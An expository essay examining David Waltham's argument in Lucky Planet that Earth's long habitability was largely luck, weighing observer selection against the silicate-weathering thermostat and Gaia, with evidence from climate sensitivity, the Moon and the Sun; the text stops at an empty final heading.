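# David Waltham's Lucky Planet: was Earth's long habitability a matter of chance?

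## The puzzle of Earth's stable climate and the book's answer

In *Lucky Planet* (2014), the geophysicist David Waltham argues that Earth's climate stayed fit for life for about four billion years largely by chance, and that Earth may therefore be the only planet of its kind in the visible universe. Waltham took a doctorate in physics and worked in the oil industry before joining Royal Holloway, University of London, in 1986, where he later headed the Earth sciences department. Publishers Weekly's review of the book (2014) quotes him as calling other advanced civilisations "inevitable", but too far away for us ever to detect.

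A planet's average temperature depends on the brightness of its star, the share of starlight the planet reflects, and the greenhouse gases in its air. All three have changed enormously over Earth's history. In *Is Earth Special?* (2014), a short essay for the magazine *The Scientist*, Waltham estimates that these changes could have moved surface temperatures by hundreds of degrees, whereas the actual swings have mostly stayed within tens. Sean McMahon, who reviewed the book for the Astrobiology Society of Britain (2015), quotes its estimate that a steady warming of 1 °C every hundred million years would have made Earth uninhabitable by now.

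### The faint young Sun

Stars like the Sun brighten as they age. In *The Goldilocks Planet?* (2019), James Kasting, a geoscientist at Penn State, explains that fusion turns hydrogen in the core into helium, which makes the core denser and hotter and speeds up fusion. The Sun began about 30% dimmer than it is now, yet the young Earth had liquid water. As evidence, Kasting cites stromatolites, layered structures built by photosynthetic microbes that lived in water at least 3.5 billion years ago, and the rarity of glaciation in the Archean, the eon that ended 2.5 billion years ago. Carl Sagan and George Mullen drew attention to the mismatch in 1972, and researchers now call it the faint young Sun problem.

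A heavier young Sun that later shed mass would have shone more brightly, but Spencer reports in *The Faint Young Sun Problem Revisited* that Sun-like stars lose too little mass, and lose it too early, for this to have helped keep Earth warm after about four billion years ago.

Three terms are needed to quantify the problem. A forcing is a change in the heating of a planet, in watts per square metre, caused by a change in its star, greenhouse gases or reflectivity. Climate sensitivity is the change in mean surface temperature per unit of forcing. A feedback is a response of the climate to a change in temperature. Positive feedbacks enlarge the change, as when warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, while negative feedbacks oppose it and so stabilise the climate. If the only feedback were that warmer bodies radiate more heat, the sensitivity would be about 0.3 kelvin per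 watt per square metre, known as the Planck sensitivity. A higher value means that the other feedbacks are positive on balance.

The sum itself is short. Waltham's *Intrinsic Climate Cooling* (2019) has a formula for the Sun's contribution, which amounts to this:

added heating = 0.25 × S × (1 − a) × (1 − L)

S is the sunlight that reaches Earth's distance today, 1361 watts per square metre. The reflected fraction, a, is 0.31, and L is the young Sun's brightness as a fraction of today's, 0.68. The factor of 0.25 accounts for Earth catching sunlight as a disc and spreading it over a sphere with four times the area. Heating has therefore increased by 0.25 × 1361 × 0.69 × 0.32, or about 75 watts per square metre, since the Sun was young. This implies about 22 K of warming at the Planck sensitivity and about 80 K at a sensitivity of 1.1, the middle of the range that covers most long-term estimates.

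Subtract those figures from today's mean of 15 °C. The smaller one puts the young Earth at about −7 °C, and most of the climate models that Waltham cites have the whole planet freezing over somewhere between −3 and −9 °C. The larger one gives −65 °C, which no geologist would defend. (In a magazine article, *Space Oddity* (2014), Waltham uses slightly bigger numbers, 90 watts and 30 °C without feedback, and gets 100 °C or more at the modern sensitivity.)

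The 80 K figure is hypothetical. It comes from a straight-line relation between forcing and temperature, which breaks down over so large a change. Waltham's only defence of the relation is that the real net change must have been small. The rocks show no such warming. Ancient temperature indicators are sparse and ambiguous, and if they show any trend it is a slow cooling, so something cancelled most of the Sun's 75 watts.

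The total warming can be written as the sensitivity multiplied by (75 + E), where E is the forcing from Earth's own evolution, meaning changes in its gases and reflectivity that were not responses to temperature. The warming stays small if the sensitivity is tiny or if E is close to −75. If E were zero, the sensitivity would have to be about 0.07, less than a quarter of the Planck value, to hold the warming to 5 K. Much of the argument over Earth's habitability is about which of these two factors kept the warming small.

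### Rocks, life or luck

A tiny sensitivity requires a thermostat, and the best candidate is the silicate weathering feedback. It works through a cycle that Kasting sets out in detail. Rain takes up carbon dioxide from the air and becomes a weak acid. The acid slowly dissolves silicate rock on land and frees calcium and bicarbonate ions, which rivers carry to the sea. Organisms there build the ions into shells of calcium carbonate, though carbonate would settle out even on a lifeless planet once enough of the ions had built up. Some of the carbonate survives on the seafloor as sediment, and its carbon is then out of the air. Moving plates carry part of this sediment deep into the Earth, where heat and pressure turn carbonate and quartz back into silicate and release the carbon dioxide, and volcanoes return it to the atmosphere. Leaving out magnesium, the whole loop fits into one reaction:

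CaSiO₃ + CO₂ ⇌ CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Weathering and burial run it to the right, the heat of the depths to the left.

The loop stabilises the climate because rock dissolves faster in a warm, wet world, while the volcanic supply of carbon dioxide does not depend on the climate. When the Sun brightens, this weathering speeds up and removes carbon dioxide until the concentration is low enough for removal to match supply again. When the planet cools, weathering slows and the gas builds up. On a fully frozen Earth, weathering would nearly stop, and volcanic carbon dioxide would accumulate until the ice melted. The cycle turns over all the carbon dioxide in air, sea and living things in about half a million years, which is much too slow to absorb fossil fuel emissions but very fast compared with the ageing of the Sun. Waltham accepts that the feedback exists but doubts that it is strong enough to overcome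 the effects of water vapour and ice, which amplify temperature changes.

James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis gives life the central role in keeping Earth habitable. Lenton and colleagues (2018), in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, define it as the claim that life and its non-living surroundings form a coupled system that "self-regulates in a habitable state". This system is only roughly like a household thermostat. Lovelock (2003), in *The living Earth*, explains that living systems need positive as well as negative feedback, and that they keep conditions within a tolerable range instead of at one set temperature. Gaia overlaps with the weathering account, since plants speed up the dissolving of rock, but the two claims are separate because weathering could steady the climate even on a lifeless planet.

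Waltham's answer is that biological and geological processes brought E close to −75 by accident. Microbes probably filled the early air with methane, a potent greenhouse gas, and oxygen from photosynthesis began to remove it about 2.4 billion years ago. Land plants appeared about 450 million years ago, sped up weathering and buried carbon. Meanwhile, Earth's interior cooled and its volcanoes gave off less carbon dioxide. Few researchers doubt that changes like these have cooled the planet. Researchers disagree about whether anything tied the rate of cooling to the rate at which the Sun brightened.

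The essay in *The Scientist* also lists the possibility that life is so adaptable that it would have thrived in almost any climate. That might explain why life fits the Earth so well, but it would not explain why the expected warming didn't happen.

### Why observers would see a lucky planet

Waltham argues from four premises that a coincidence on this scale is a respectable explanation here, even though it sounds like a poor one.

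1. There are a great many planets. Waltham counts about 10²² stars in the visible universe, most of them with planets.
2. On planets that start out with oceans, geological and biological evolution cools the climate at rates that vary from one world to the next and have no connection with the rate at which the star brightens.
3. The two trends therefore cancel closely, over billions of years, on only a few planets. The others overheat, or lose their greenhouse gases too fast and freeze.
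4. Intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve, so they appear only on those few.

If all four hold, every observer will find that their planet has a long history of mild climate, however rare such histories are. This bias is called observer selection, and it arises because observers can exist only where conditions allowed them to appear. Waltham calls it anthropic selection.

In Waltham's account, there was a large population of planets with all sorts of histories, and anthropic selection determines only which of them anyone observes. Nothing steered Earth's climate towards people. In a later review article, also titled *Is Earth Special?*, he insists that this selection "has not altered any of Earth's properties". In *Space Oddity*, he compares it to a problem in geological fieldwork. Hard rocks stick out of the ground and soft ones erode, so a geologist who studies only exposed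 rock gets a false idea of what lies beneath a landscape.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which fails if a strong thermostat exists, because a thermostat would keep planets habitable even if their trends did not match. Premise 2 needs less variety than it might seem to. Had Earth's own cooling been half as strong, some 37 watts of solar heating would have gone uncancelled, enough for roughly 37 K of warming at a sensitivity of 1. Premise 2 is therefore compatible with *Intrinsic Climate Cooling*, written five years after the book, which proposes that all Earth-like planets cool at rates of the same order of magnitude. Those rates could still differ by a factor of two either way, which could ruin a climate.

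After reviewing the disagreements about how weathering works, Kasting concludes that its overall feedback must be negative over long periods, since otherwise Earth's climate would not be stable. If observer selection is at work, the stability of this one planet cannot support that conclusion, because observers on a lucky planet would also see a stable past. This does not affect Kasting's other support, which comes from rock chemistry and climate models. Observers on a well-regulated planet would see a mild past too, so Earth's mild past is not evidence for luck either, and the case for chance needs other evidence.

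Waltham's clearest example of the bias is that life's early start on Earth does not show that life begins easily wherever it can, as some astrobiologists have thought. Life appeared here perhaps within 200 million years of the first liquid water. Observers then took about four billion years to evolve, and the brightening Sun will probably leave Earth habitable for only about one billion more. If other worlds keep to a similar timetable, a planet where life begins two billion years late will become uninhabitable before observers evolve. Suppose life starts promptly on one suitable planet in a million, and late or never on the rest. Every observer would still live on a planet where it started promptly, and would find evidence of the early start in the rocks. The early start does not show that life rarely begins either, and Waltham does not use it that way. His reasoning depends on four billion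 years being a typical wait. If observers often evolved within one billion, late-starting planets would have them too, and Earth's early start would be some evidence that life begins easily.

### Forerunners and reviewers

This reasoning predates the book. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the anthropic principle in 1974. Carter (1983) later explained that he wanted a middle course between the old belief that humans are at the centre of the universe and the equally unjustified belief that their position cannot be special at all. He wrote that their position is "necessarily privileged to some extent". Carter also proposed that intelligence depends on a few very improbable evolutionary steps, and *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (Watson, 2008) used that model to explain why complex life and intelligence appeared so late on Earth. Andrew Watson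 had worked with Lovelock on the Gaia theory, but then raised the possibility that a long habitable past reflects observer selection instead of regulation. By 2003 Lovelock was naming him among the theory's critics.

The most similar earlier book for general readers was *Rare Earth* (2000), by Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee. It argues that complex life is uncommon because it needs a long chain of fortunate circumstances, according to the summary in Centauri Dreams' *Rare Earth?* (2009). Waltham's argument centers on climate, and he disagrees with Ward and Brownlee about how the Moon affects it.

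Reviewers mostly liked the book. Matt Ridley wrote in *The Times* that it had changed his mind. In *This planet and its moon are so peculiar*, he lists Waltham's three candidate explanations as "God, Gaia and Goldilocks" and puts the missing warming at ten degrees, less than half of what the Planck sensitivity gives. Kirkus Reviews (2014) called the argument "bold, unwavering", but its summary wrongly says that the book attacks, rather than defends, the idea that Earth is exceptional. Peet (2014), in *Fine-tuned for life?*, a review in the newspaper *Evangelicals Now*, found the book fascinating. Even Kasting, whose work on weathering supports the rival answer, wrote a friendly endorsement for the cover, adding that Waltham's pessimism was all the more reason to go into space and look.

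Reviewers raised peripheral objections. Publishers Weekly thought the basic premise unsurprising and the conclusion "somewhat depressing". A blogger remarked in *Review of "Lucky Planet"* (2014) that a civilisation could colonise planets without billions of years of stable climate, so there are plenty of empty planets to settle. McMahon, an astrobiologist then at Yale, found the book persuasive but complained that it is sometimes unclear whether life itself, complex life or intelligence is meant to be rare. His complaint is fair, and more serious than he made it sound, because the four premises concern only observers and are compatible with a galaxy full of microbes. He also regretted that the book does not discuss the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations.

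Waltham has since grown more careful. In the book's opening pages, which a website reprints as *David Waltham on Earth as the Oddball Planet*, he wrote, "Personally, I no longer have doubts." His later review article examines the Sun, the Moon, the oceans, the magnetic field and plate tectonics, and finds no convincing evidence of observer selection in any one of them alone. It finds only "tentative support" in the coincidence that the Sun, Earth's axis and Earth's cooling interior keep the planet habitable for surprisingly similar spans of time.

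## Waltham's evidence from climate, the Moon and the Sun

Since Earth's mild past cannot decide between luck and regulation, Waltham needs other evidence, and his main argument starts from measurements of climate sensitivity.

### How strongly the climate responds

In *Space Oddity*, Waltham cites an estimate of past climate sensitivity, pooled from 22 studies, of 0.3 to 1.9 kelvin per watt per square metre. The whole range lies at or above the Planck sensitivity, so he concludes that it rules out significant negative feedback for at least the last 65 million years.

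The range comes from the PALAEOSENS Project Members, in *Making sense of palaeoclimate sensitivity* (2012), and it does not support that conclusion. A calculated sensitivity depends heavily on which changes researchers count as forcing. For this range, the group used only estimates that counted the reflectivity of land ice and carbon dioxide, with or without other greenhouse gases. For the last 800,000 years, the group gets a sensitivity of about 3.1 when carbon dioxide is the only forcing, 1.1 when it adds land ice, and 0.7 when it also adds other greenhouse gases, dust and vegetation.

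The silicate weathering feedback works by changing the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose the Sun adds 10 watts of heating, weathering removes enough carbon dioxide to offset 9 of them, and the planet warms by 1 K. A geologist who counts both changes as forcings divides 1 K by the remaining 1 watt and reports a sensitivity of 1, well above the Planck value. Dividing by the Sun's 10 watts gives 0.1, well below it. Waltham used the first number but needed the second, which treats weathering as a feedback. Many of the studies also cover ice-age cycles, which are too short for weathering to have much effect. The range does show that the faster feedbacks, such as water vapour and sea ice, amplify changes on balance, so any stabilising feedback has more to counteract.

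*Intrinsic Climate Cooling* has a better version of the argument. Waltham takes from a graph by Abbot and colleagues (2012) that weathering multiplies sensitivity by about 0.5, give or take 0.2. In their model, this lowers a typical sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.45, or to 0.27 if weathering has its strongest effect. He accepts that 0.27 amounts to weak negative feedback. The Sun has added about 75 watts, which would still cause 34 K of warming at 0.45 and 20 K at 0.27. If these figures are right, weathering reduced the Sun's warming but could not have offset it alone. However, they come from a single model, which Abbot and colleagues built to study how land area affects weathering.

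Waltham also argues that negative feedback can reduce warming but should not turn it into cooling. In *On the absence of solar evolution-driven warming through the Phanerozoic*, Waltham (2014) reported that temperatures over the Phanerozoic, the last 539 million years, show gradual cooling or no trend, although solar heating rose by 4.4%. He acknowledged that data errors and natural variation might hide a warming trend.

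*A 485-million-year history of Earth's surface temperature* (Judd, Tierney and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the Sun's heating increased by 9.8 watts per square metre over that period. That would warm the Earth by about 3 K at the Planck sensitivity, which excludes feedbacks, or 11 K at a sensitivity of 1.1 K per watt per square metre. The paper's temperature reconstruction, which combines chemical traces of ancient sea temperatures with climate simulations, ranges from 11 to 36 °C, a span more than twice the larger of those two warmings.

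The same reconstruction makes it harder to say what offset the Sun's brightening. Temperature follows carbon dioxide closely, with about 8 °C of warming per doubling and no clear sign of the change in the Sun. If falling carbon dioxide had offset the brightening, the air of the Paleozoic, which ended about 252 million years ago, should have held far more of the gas than recent air did at similar temperatures. Judd and colleagues find that the concentrations largely overlap. When they combine the effects of sunlight and carbon dioxide, the total forcing is below its preindustrial level for 84% of the Paleozoic, much of which was warmer than the preindustrial world. They suspect that changes in reflectivity or in gases such as methane explain the mismatch. A rise of 0.03 in the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects would be enough to offset the brightening, and part of that rise may have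 come from dry land, which grew from about 15% of the surface to 30%. The Sun did not cause the land to spread, so this offset would be the kind of accident Waltham has in mind.

*Future climate forcing potentially without precedent in the last 420 million years* (2017) had reached a different result from much of the same carbon dioxide data. It found that a long decline in carbon dioxide cancelled almost all of about 9 watts of solar forcing, and attributed the decline to weathering and the spread of land plants. More recent work also favours regulation. *Tight regulation of Earth's long-term temperature over Phanerozoic time* (2026) concludes that negative feedbacks such as weathering kept long-term average temperatures within a relatively tight range. For the Proterozoic, the eon before the Phanerozoic, *Oxygen isotope ensemble reveals Earth's seawater, temperature, and carbon cycle history*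 finds a temperate climate where others had inferred a hot one. If that is right, there was much less of the long cooling that Waltham thinks no thermostat could produce.

Waltham (2014), in *The Sensitivity of Earth's Climate History*, used a simple climate model to look for a different sign of luck. A warmer planet gives off more heat, but the extra water vapour in its air makes it a less efficient radiator. In the model, the outgoing heat therefore reaches a maximum at some temperature, and a planet that absorbs more sunlight than this maximum undergoes runaway warming. With Waltham's best guesses for past temperatures and sensitivity, Earth has always been within a few percent of the limit. He sees no reason why Gaia would keep a planet so close to disaster. Observer selection would explain this closeness if planets usually cool too slowly, because Earth would then be an outlier that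 cooled just fast enough.

Once Waltham includes the uncertainties, the Sun's heating may have been only 70 to 90% of the maximum, which makes the coincidence much less impressive. The result also depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity. If a planet's efficiency as a radiator falls linearly as it warms, today's Earth is at about 96% of the maximum with a sensitivity of 1.1, but only about 53% with a sensitivity of 0.45, the value that allows for weathering.

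### The Moon and the planets

*Lucky Planet* concludes that the best place to look for evidence is the Moon. The Moon and Sun pull on the bulge around Earth's equator, which makes the planet's axis trace a slow circle, a motion called precession. One circuit takes 26,000 years, a rate of 50 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The other planets tilt Earth's orbit back and forth at several rates, and the important one closest to the precession rate is about 26 arcseconds a year. If precession slowed to that rate, the two motions would reinforce each other, and Earth's obliquity, the tilt of its axis, could change by tens of degrees within a few million years.

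Without the Moon's pull, Earth's precession would slow to less than 26 arcseconds a year, which could destabilise the climate. Many researchers therefore credit the Moon with keeping the climate stable. *Long-Term Earth-Moon Evolution With High-Level Orbit and Ocean Tide Models* (2021) supports that view, since its simulations show that precession was even faster in the distant past, and so further from the unstable range.

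Waltham objects that moons do not suddenly vanish. In *Is Earth Special?*, his 2019 review article, he traces how a real planet and moon change over time. The Moon raises tides, and their friction slows Earth's spin and drives the Moon outwards. Both changes slow the precession, which will fall below the threshold in about 1.5 billion years. A heavier moon would raise stronger tides and bring on the instability sooner. Waltham estimates that, all else being equal, a Moon about 10% heavier would already have made the axis unstable. Brasser and colleagues (2013) put the figure at no more than about 50%.

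If the Moon had been heavier, Earth and the Moon would probably also have had more spin, which delays the instability of Earth's axis. The Moon formed when another young planet hit Earth, and heavier moons tend to come from more energetic collisions, which also leave the pair with more spin. When Waltham simulated 500 such collisions, 70% of the resulting systems kept a stable axis for longer than 4.5 billion years. The share fell as moons got heavier, and most systems with moons above 2.5 times the mass of ours became unstable. So a planet does not need a large moon to keep its axis steady, and the axis is more likely to stay steady with a small one.

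The Moon's chemistry is almost identical to Earth's, and the collisions violent enough to explain this would have left the pair with too much spin. One proposed solution, the evection resonance, transfers some of the excess to Earth's orbit around the Sun. If this happened, our Moon looks more remarkable, because the heaviest moon compatible with a stable axis has only about 1.1 times its mass, and only about 2% of the simulated moons come closer to the limit without passing it. Observer selection could explain this only if a heavy moon benefits life in some way. Waltham suggests that the collision may have stirred Earth's core and so made a lasting magnetic field possible, but he does not claim that it did.

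His most ambitious test concerned the Milankovitch cycles, slow changes in Earth's orbit and tilt that set the timing of the ice ages. Waltham's *Testing Anthropic Selection* (2011) started from the idea that rapid climate change reduces biodiversity. Tropical rainforests and the deep seafloor both have stable temperatures and many species, even though the seafloor has little food. If observers need a rich biosphere, they should live on planets with slow cycles.

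According to the abstract quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Earth Is Not Random*, Waltham compared Earth with synthetic populations of similar planets in three tests. One varied the properties of Earth and the Moon and examined obliquity. The other two varied the positions of individual planets and the overall structure of the Solar System, and examined changes in eccentricity, which measures how far an orbit departs from a circle. Earth's cycles were unusually slow in every test, at the 5% significance level or better, and Waltham put the probability of all three results arising by chance below 10⁻⁵.

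Three independent results, each with a 5% probability, would occur together by chance once in 8,000 trials, so a combined probability below one in 100,000 requires at least one much stronger result. The tests are also probably not fully independent, since two of them concern the eccentricity of the same orbit.

The planetary tests have not held up well. They used approximations that Laplace and Lagrange devised two centuries ago, as *Is Earth Special?* acknowledges, and put Jupiter within 0.8% of the best distance for slow cycles. Horner and colleagues (2015) found no such optimum in full numerical simulations, where Earth's orbit became steadier as they moved Jupiter closer to the Sun. In *Quantifying the Influence of Jupiter on the Earth's Orbital Cycles*, Horner and Vervoort (2019) found that Earth's cycles fall in the middle of the simulated range, in both speed and size. *The Dependence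 of Earth Milankovitch Cycles on Martian Mass* (2025) shows that if Mars were ten times heavier, Earth's main obliquity cycle would lengthen from 41,000 years to between 45,000 and 55,000, so a similar system could produce a slower cycle than the present one.

The starting idea is also open to dispute. Nautilus reports growing evidence that planets with larger swings in orbit and tilt may be more hospitable to life. Waltham himself notes in the 2019 review that hard conditions may encourage evolutionary innovation, and that *Homo sapiens* appeared when the climate was unstable.

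### Why the Sun is not a red dwarf

About 86% of stars are smaller than the Sun. The smallest, called red dwarfs, burn their fuel so slowly that they can last about a hundred times as long as the Sun. If their planets are habitable, they account for most of the habitable time in the universe, and it is odd that humans orbit a yellow star.

In 1983, Carter published a model to explain a coincidence in timing. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, not far short of the roughly 6 billion for which the Sun will allow life here, yet the pace of evolution should have no connection to the lifetime of a star. Carter's explanation was that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than any planet stays habitable. In his model, it requires n very unlikely evolutionary steps, known as hard steps, which most living worlds never complete.

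When a step is this unlikely, the chance that it has happened by time t is proportional to t. The chance that n of them have happened in sequence is therefore proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that succeed within a habitable lifetime T, the share that have done so by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, and the average time of success works out as:

average arrival time = T × n / (n + 1)

With three steps and a lifetime of 6 billion years, observers should appear after 4.5 billion years on average, as they did on Earth. The number of steps is very uncertain, though, because the estimate rests on a single case. The 2019 review puts Earth's lifetime, as limited by the Sun, at 6.5 billion years, give or take one billion. With that range, the formula allows between 1.5 and 4.5 steps.

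If n is 3, a planet that stays habitable a hundred times longer is 100³, or one million, times more likely to produce observers eventually. But the universe is under 14 billion years old, so no red dwarf planet has yet had more than about twice the Sun's 6 billion years, which makes observers at most about eight times more likely. The factor of a million applies only to someone who expects to be a typical member of all the observers who will ever live. It also requires the steps to stay hard over hundreds of billions of years, since no planet's chance can rise above one.

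Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the model itself in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They argue that the steps may not have been improbable. Each may have followed once the environment permitted it, for instance once the air held enough oxygen. A step can look unique because rival lineages died out or because the first to succeed crowded out the rest. In that case Earth's development set the timing, and extra time raises the chance of observers evolving much less than tⁿ implies. Red dwarfs would still be numerous and long-lived, so a milder puzzle would remain. Observers might also evolve sooner on planets whose environments developed faster, which bears on Waltham's premise that they need billions of years.

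Astronomers have suggested many reasons why red dwarfs might be bad for life, including violent flares, excessive early brightness that could strip away a planet's water, and tides that slow the planet's rotation, though others dispute each one. *Intrinsic Climate Cooling* adds Waltham's own reason, based on its proposal that ocean planets all cool at similar rates. The Sun brightened fast enough to keep the cooling Earth from freezing, but a small star brightens far more slowly, so its ocean planets could freeze.

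Waltham compares Earth with a planet that has the same early sunlight and the same intrinsic cooling, so any difference in temperature comes from their stars. He assumes the planet freezes over once it is 20 K colder than Earth was at the same age. Around a star of 0.6 solar masses, this happens well before 1.5 billion years at a sensitivity of 1.1, and just before 5 billion years at 0.2. Overheating would take 43 billion years. Even on his most generous assumptions about freezing, the planet lasts only 8.5 billion years.

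The figure of 5 billion years looks too early. At a sensitivity of 0.2, a 20 K gap requires 100 watts, and in the solar model Waltham uses, the Sun will not have gained that much until it is about 5.7 billion years old. The difference is small compared with 43 billion years. A lower sensitivity would matter more. At 0.07, the value at which weathering alone would have kept Earth's warming to 5 K, the planet would need a gap of nearly 290 watts to freeze. The paper does not consider values that low.

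Waltham points out that his calculation assumes similar cooling rates, so it cannot be evidence for them. The support comes from models of Earth's carbon cycle, in which about two thirds of the cooling comes from geology that other planets might share. In one model, making a planet 25 times heavier changes its effective carbon dioxide release by less than a factor of two. However, geophysicists disagree about what plate tectonics requires, and even about whether larger planets are more likely to have it.

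If the idea is right, planets of Sun-like stars need much less luck than Waltham argues, because any ocean planet around a star of about the Sun's mass starts with roughly the right balance. Halving the cooling rate would lower the ideal stellar mass only from 1 solar mass to about 0.8, and doubling it would raise the ideal to about 1.2. Some luck is still necessary, but the galaxy has billions of stars in this range.

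### The search for signs of selection

In his 2019 review, *Is Earth Special?*, Waltham applies a stricter test to all these properties. Every planet is unusual in some way, so he also asks whether a property plausibly helps life and whether its exact value is close to the best possible.

| Property | How unusual is it? | Is its value finely tuned? |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's mass | About 14% of stars are heavier | No accepted evidence |
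| Earth's distance from the Sun | About 20% of Sun-like stars have an Earth-mass planet in the habitable zone | No; an orbit 16% wider would stay habitable longer |
| A large moon | 2 to 25% of rocky planets may have one at least half as heavy as ours | Possibly; it may be close to the heaviest that allows a stable axis |
| Widely spaced giant planets | Roughly 10% of planetary systems have them | Later simulations undermined the evidence |

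None of these is convincing alone, but a combination of moderately rare properties can be very rare. If twelve independent properties each occur in one planet in ten, only one planet in a trillion would have them all, and the galaxy has about 200 billion planets. However, it is hard to show that observers need all twelve.

The remaining coincidence is that two habitable lifetimes are similar. The Sun should keep Earth habitable for about 6.5 billion years in total, and Earth's axis should stay stable for about 7.5 billion, with an uncertainty of 1.5 billion. The first depends on the mass of a star and the second on the details of a collision. If such lifetimes were usually too short for observers to evolve, observers would find themselves on planets where each was just long enough, because planets with time to spare would be even rarer. But in Waltham's own simulation, most planets with moons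 kept a stable axis for longer than Earth's present age, unless the evection resonance took away their spin. The orbits of the Solar System's planets don't fit the pattern either, since they should remain stable for at least 10 billion years.

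## Chance against self-regulation by rocks or life

Earth's star, Moon and orbit show at best faint signs of selection, so the case for luck depends mainly on whether anything regulated the climate. The two candidates are the weathering thermostat and Gaia, which people often conflate. Evidence for the thermostat does not support Gaia, and refuting Gaia would not establish luck, because the thermostat could still have regulated the climate.

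### A thermostat that needs no life

The best argument that something must regulate the climate comes from the carbon budget. The carbon cycle replaces the whole stock of surface carbon in 100,000 to 500,000 years. If weathering and burial removed carbon at a steady rate 25% faster than volcanoes supplied it, the stock would run out in 400,000 to 2 million years.

Robert Berner and Ken Caldeira published this argument in 1997. According to Tyrrell (2020), *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, they concluded that such a shortfall would freeze the oceans within a few million years, and that the opposite imbalance would boil them away within a few tens of millions. Earth has stayed habitable for three or four billion years. Berner and Caldeira argued that without strong negative feedback, the climate would have wandered at random, with almost no chance of staying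 habitable for so long.

Because of observer selection, Earth's long habitability alone cannot prove that its climate was regulated. Geological data support regulation more directly, suggesting that carbon gains and losses have usually matched to within a few percent. But a balanced carbon budget does not fix the temperature, since a planet could balance its carbon at 5 °C or at 45 °C and drift from one to the other while gains and losses stayed closely matched. The argument therefore refutes the idea that the climate was entirely unregulated, but not Waltham's claim that luck decided where the climate ended up.

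Tyrrell, an ocean scientist at the University of Southampton, lists several reasons to doubt that weathering supplies the feedback. Field studies suggest that weathering depends strongly on the supply of fresh rock as well as on climate. Its rate apparently did not fall as the world cooled over the past 66 million years. Some researchers credit the burial of organic carbon, not weathering, with ending an intense warm spell 56 million years ago.

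The steady weathering rate is weaker evidence against the feedback than it looks, because a working feedback would also produce a steady rate in a cooling world if the volcanic supply of carbon dioxide were constant. Over long periods, weathering has to remove carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supply it, whatever the temperature. If rising mountains expose fresh rock, weathering speeds up, carbon dioxide falls, and the planet cools until weathering slows to its original rate.

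Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, looked for the feedback in past temperatures themselves. With no feedback, they reasoned, temperature follows a random walk:

dT/dt = aη(t)

Here η is random noise and a sets its strength. The typical change grows with the square root of the interval, so an interval a hundred times longer brings changes ten times larger. A stabilising feedback adds a pull back towards a resting temperature:

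dT/dt = −T/τ + aη(t)

T is now the distance from that resting temperature, and on intervals much longer than τ the changes stop growing.

Arnscheidt and Rothman analyzed five temperature records from seafloor fossils and Antarctic ice, the longest of which cover about 66 million years. For intervals of every length, they compared the average temperature of the first half with that of the second. Up to about 4,000 years, the differences grew as in a random walk. Between 4,000 and 400,000 years they hardly grew, except in the last few million years, when the ice ages complicate the pattern. That range fits regulation by weathering, which should respond over about 100,000 years, with ocean mixing and carbonate chemistry contributing at the shorter end.

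Beyond 400,000 years the differences grew like a random walk again. Weathering should still be working on these timescales, so Arnscheidt and Rothman suggest that it pulls the climate towards a balance point that moves as mountains rise or new plants evolve. The data show no sign of anything pulling the balance point back. They cannot rule out an unknown destabilising feedback instead, but either explanation leaves the climate without a long-term stabiliser. MIT News (2022) quotes Arnscheidt as concluding that "pure luck likely also played a role".

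The unregulated part of the simple model they use to reproduce this pattern typically drifts about 12 K in 66 million years. Over four billion years, this random walk would drift about 95 K, enough to make most planets uninhabitable. That extrapolation goes sixty times beyond the data and may well be too pessimistic. Over 485 million years the random walk would typically drift 33 K, but the reconstruction by Judd and colleagues spans only 25 K between its coldest and warmest points. A weak long-term limit on drift may exist, as the 2026 work on tight regulation also concludes.

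The thermostat's reliability on other planets would depend on what supplies it with rock. Coy, Kite and Graham (2025), in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*, simulated lifeless worlds on which continents, represented as discs, drift and collide at random. Collisions raise mountains, which erode and expose fresh minerals. Elsewhere the soil ages, loses its minerals and responds less and less to the climate.

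When only collisions supplied fresh minerals, 16% of the simulated planets lasted four billion years without freezing over or becoming too hot for complex life. The share rose to 95% once the model allowed for dust and ordinary erosion, which keep even old soils slightly fresh. Including a brightening star and declining volcanism cut it to 32%, and adding weathering on the seafloor raised it to 97%. In the model's formula, seafloor weathering responds more than four times as strongly to temperature as weathering on land.

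Coy and colleagues treat a global freeze as the end of habitability, although Earth probably recovered from several, so their survival rates may be too low. Even so, the same basic thermostat almost never fails in one version and fails two times in three in another, because of a seafloor process that nobody has measured well.

### Gaia and its critics

Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed in 1974 that the atmosphere shows regulation "by and for the biosphere". Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, recounts how they asked what each gas in the air was for, as a physiologist asks about a protein in blood. Evolutionary biologists objected that natural selection produces such functions by sorting among many reproducing individuals, whereas Earth has only one biosphere, which does not reproduce. They also argued that organisms that gave up some reproductive success to improve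 the shared environment would lose out to cheats that did not.

Lenton replies that Gaia does not require such sacrifices. Oxygen is a waste product of photosynthesis, and a cell that stopped releasing it would gain nothing. This removes the problem of cheats but does not explain why life's by-products should stabilize the climate more often than they destabilize it.

In *Lucky Planet*, Waltham says the Gaia hypothesis reverses cause and effect. He argues that Earth has a rich biosphere because its climate stayed stable, not the other way round. This is a fair objection to treating the long coexistence of life and a mild climate as proof of Gaia, since both accounts predict it, but it does not show that life had no stabilising effect.

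Tyrrell attacks Gaia more directly, arguing that it lacks a clear mechanism and conflicts with recent evidence. He also blames life for some of Earth's worst climates, including extreme glaciations which he says followed the arrival of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and, much later, the spread of the first forests. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, he recalls that Lovelock's books first drew him to the subject, but that he ended up writing a book against the hypothesis. An audience of mainly Earth scientists later rejected his suggestion that chance might have been involved. Lenton concedes that life sometimes destabilises the planet and claims only that habitability has improved on average.

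### Selection without offspring

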